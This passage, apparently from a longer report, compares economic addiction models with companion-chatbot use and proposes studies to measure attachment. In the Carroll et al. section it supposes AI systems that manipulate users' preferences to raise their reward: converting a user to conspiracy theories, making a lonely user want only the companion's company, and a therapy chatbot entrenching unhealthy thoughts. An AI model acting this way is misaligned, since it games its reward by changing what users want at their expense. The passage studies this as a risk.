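Economists have written more developed models of how past use affects present choices. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) assume that people look ahead and choose what is best over their whole lives. Becker and Murphy apply their model to addictions to work, television and other people as well as to drugs, so it covers a companion chatbot without any assumption about dopamine.

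In their model, past use builds up a stock, $S$, which gradually fades. If $c$ is current use and $\delta$ is the rate of fading, the stock changes at the rate

$$\dot S = c - \delta S$$

A person is potentially addicted if using more now leads them to use more later. This happens when

$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}$$

Here $\alpha_{cS}$ is how much past use adds to the value of another unit today, and $\sigma$ is how heavily the person discounts the future. The right-hand side measures how much more harmful each addition to the stock is than the last. Past use has to raise the value of present use enough to outweigh this growing future harm, which matters less to an impatient person.

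When this effect is strong, the model has a tipping point. In another invented example, suppose that 20 per cent of the stock, $S$, fades each year and that the person's best plan is to use $0.3S - 1$ units a year. With a stock of 10, they use 2 units and lose 2, so the stock stays the same. With a stock of 12, they use 2.6 and lose 2.4, and their use keeps growing. With a stock of 8, they use 1.4 and lose 1.6, and their use eventually falls to zero.

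A temporary event can therefore have a permanent effect. Becker and Murphy give the example of a teenager who becomes addicted through peer pressure and stays addicted after it ends. A man who relied on a companion chatbot for three months after a divorce might likewise build up enough past use to keep using it long after he had recovered. The model also predicts that strong addictions end abruptly, because someone who cuts down but stays above the tipping point will drift back up.

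Critics objected that the model implies addicted people are happy, when many are miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that misery may have led these people to the drug, and that they would be even unhappier without it. By this reasoning, a lonely user's continued visits would be evidence that the chatbot is the best option they have. This is a fair warning against taking away someone's comfort, but it assumes that people's choices reliably show what is good for them, which the research on "wanting" calls into question.

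Becker and Murphy's account of people who say they want to quit is less convincing. They compare these people to single people who say they want to marry, and expect both groups to act once the long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh the short-term drawbacks. This explains delay and failed attempts, but it doesn't explain why the woman with the thalamic electrode wanted others to limit her access to it, since someone who always chooses what is best for them shouldn't need such limits.

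The main evidence for the model is that smokers seem to look ahead. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990) estimate that a permanent 10 per cent price rise cuts smoking by 4 per cent at first and 7.5 per cent in the long run. A rise lasting one period cuts smoking by 3 per cent in that period and by about 0.7 per cent in the period before. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* shows that earlier results of this kind were fragile, but it also reports that smoking fell after American states passed tax rises but before the rises took effect, which is better evidence of foresight.

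### Cue-triggered mistakes

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, start from three different premises:

1. People with addictions often use the drug by mistake.
2. Past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes.
3. They know this about themselves and try to manage it.

Their model also allows for foresight because of the third premise, so a smoker who cuts down before a tax rise is consistent with both models.

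*From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005), a plainer account of the model, traces the mistakes to the brain's system for predicting pleasure. With ordinary goods, this system learns from experience, so its predictions roughly match the pleasure that follows. An addictive drug acts on the system directly, and cues then trigger a greatly exaggerated prediction. The user can sometimes override the impulse but cannot correct the prediction by thinking about it. In Robinson and Berridge's slightly different account, a person can correctly expect little pleasure and still want the drug.

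In the model, a person in the cold mode chooses what they prefer, which may or may not be the drug, while a person in the hot mode always uses it. Their past use, their way of living and chance encounters with cues affect how likely they are to enter the hot mode. Enjoyable ways of living bring more cues, so a former drinker can lower the risk by staying at home but has to give up parties. One simulation has 51 states of addiction, and each week of use has a 5 per cent chance of moving the person up one state, which therefore takes about 20 weeks of use on average.

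This model explains failed attempts to quit better than Becker and Murphy's does. Bernheim and Rangel cite figures showing that in 2000, 70 per cent of smokers wanted to quit completely and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day to try, but only 4.7 per cent lasted more than three months. The model also explains why some people enter locked treatment centres or take a medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant. They restrict their future choices because they expect to choose badly.

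A general assistant such as ChatGPT would make cues hard to avoid. A former drinker can stay out of bars, but a person who uses the same program for company and for work sees it every morning. Bernheim and Rangel favour policies that remove cues or help people control themselves without forcing them. For a chatbot, this could mean turning off notifications or separating the companion from the work tool.

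The two models predict different effects from the steady lift. In Becker and Murphy's model, the stock depends on how much a person has used, whether in bursts or continuously, so a steady lift could build up a strong addiction. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, cues trigger mistakes, so a lift without cues should cause few mistakes. Research on cocaine fits Bernheim and Rangel's prediction better, because the timing of the doses affected rats' motivation more than the total amount did.

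### Systems that change what people want

Both economic models assume that people have stable preferences, even if they sometimes fail to act on them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an AI system can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. The paper represents a person's evaluations by a reward function, $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for everything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including emotions. Improving someone's mood can therefore change how they judge the improvement.

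One common way to train a system is to add up the rewards people give it at each moment:

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is what the system does, and $\theta_t$ is the person's state of mind. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks do roughly this. The sum can be high because the system gives people what they want, or because it makes them easier to please.

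Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first time the system shows him one, he gives it a reward of −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives each further exposure a reward of 100. Over ten steps the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the best policy by this measure is to convert him. Similarly, an adaptive companion with the goal of keeping a lonely user might get more reward by making him want only its company than by helping him find friends.

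The obvious remedy, judging everything by what the person wanted at the start, would protect Bob if he began as a sceptic but keep him a conspiracy theorist if he was already one. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would go on encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

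Shortening how far ahead the system plans only partly helps. A system that plans far ahead has time to profit from changing someone, but one that plans less far ahead has other incentives to influence them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found warm chatbots most appealing in the first conversation, which suggests one such incentive. Training a chatbot on single conversations would therefore favour warmth that people later enjoy less.

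Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences change. Each either risked unwanted influence or was so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many situations. They also note that the same mathematics can describe influence that most people would welcome. Bob could instead be a man who dislikes exercise until a coach persuades him to try it. The formal model can't be used to determine which change is good, but it shows that a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that a change was good when the system helped to produce that satisfaction.

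The chatbot trial provides some evidence that using AI can change what people want from it. Discussing personal matters rather than politics for a month raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points out of 100. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later, so repeated use seems to matter. Warm chatbots also moved people about 14 points towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool. But because each chatbot's level of warmth was fixed, the trial does not show that a system would learn to shift people's preferences for its own reward.

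### Why the comparison may overstate entrenchment

If Bernheim and Rangel are right that experience normally keeps predictions of pleasure accurate, a chatbot that becomes dull should gradually lose its attraction, because it does not act on the brain directly as a drug does. Gambling is a problem for this argument, because some people become addicted to slot machines, which do not act on the brain directly either. A steady lift in mood lacks a slot machine's unpredictable wins, but an AI companion that adapts to its user could easily give unpredictable rewards.

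Addiction research also concentrates on the people most severely affected. Bernheim and Rangel cite an estimate that 15 to 16 per cent of people who use cocaine become addicted within ten years of first using it. If only a minority of people who try addictive drugs become addicted, a model based on that minority will exaggerate the effect on a typical chatbot user. A product with hundreds of millions of users could still harm a great many people even if most don't become addicted, which would be a reason to find out who is vulnerable.

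### Why it may understate entrenchment

People with addictions often sincerely wish to stop, and the harm to their health, finances and families pushes many of them to do so. Users of a pleasant, cheap AI system might have no wish to stop and suffer no such harm.

In the worked example, the total settles at 7, which is 2 more than the person needs to stay. If expense or quarrels at home took 2.5 points off the total, it would fall to 4.5 and the person would leave. Without those drawbacks the person stays, even though the system is no more attractive. People took longest to give up cigarettes, perhaps partly because the immediate drawbacks of smoking are small, and those of a free app that annoyed nobody would be even smaller.

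A better mood could also remove the dissatisfaction that prompts people to reconsider how they live. Someone who feels fine every evening may never ask whether they would rather be seeing friends. Zhao and colleagues' trial suggests that people can be worse off without noticing, since participants became less lonely when they gave up AI.

Staying for these reasons is not necessarily a problem, because a person who feels well with few downsides may have found something good. But someone who has lost sight of a better life could give the same answer when asked whether they want to continue.

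The two arguments are compatible. People could feel almost no "wanting" for a steady lift in mood and still very rarely give it up. The addiction model would then correctly predict little craving but fail to explain most of why they keep it.

### Measurements that would tell these apart

At a minimum, researchers need to have people rate "liking" and "wanting" separately and repeatedly. They could ask how much people want to use the system when its icon or a notification appears, and how much they enjoy it while using it. They should also ask about wellbeing at random times, because a question asked straight after a conversation will mostly measure the lift. The theory predicts that "wanting" will rise more than "liking" if the lift is available on demand, but not if the lift is steady. Since the lift may affect people's judgement, researchers should also ask them whether the arrangement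 is good for them before it starts, while it is running and after a long break.

Effort tests would show how strongly people are drawn to the system. Researchers could make people wait a little longer each time before it opens, or charge them a little more, and record when they give up. If people work harder when a notification appears but don't enjoy the session more, that would be good evidence of cue-triggered "wanting". If most leave as soon as they have to wait a few minutes, they were using the system because it was easy to access, not because they had a strong urge.

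Offering users a free option to lock themselves out for a month would help distinguish the economic models. In Becker and Murphy's model, nobody gains from giving up a choice, so few people should take the lock. Bernheim and Rangel predict that people who expect to make mistakes will want it. However, users who are content and don't want to leave would also refuse, so low uptake would not prove that users were choosing well.

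The most informative results would come from tracking people after their access ends, including their mood, their contact with others and whether they return to the system when they can. In the worked example, a person whose "wanting" fades by 2 per cent a week would still return after a month, and so would someone who simply enjoys the system. Their behaviour would differ only after 26 weeks. With a two-week follow-up like Zhao's, or even a three-month one, researchers could mistake a slowly fading urge for a lasting benefit.

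A trial could include the people who become most attached by enrolling participants before they have used the system and randomly assigning each of them a date on which access will end. They would agree to this at the start, when agreeing is easy. Some would probably object when the date arrived, and researchers could record how many did, how hard they tried to regain access, and whether they still wanted it six months later.
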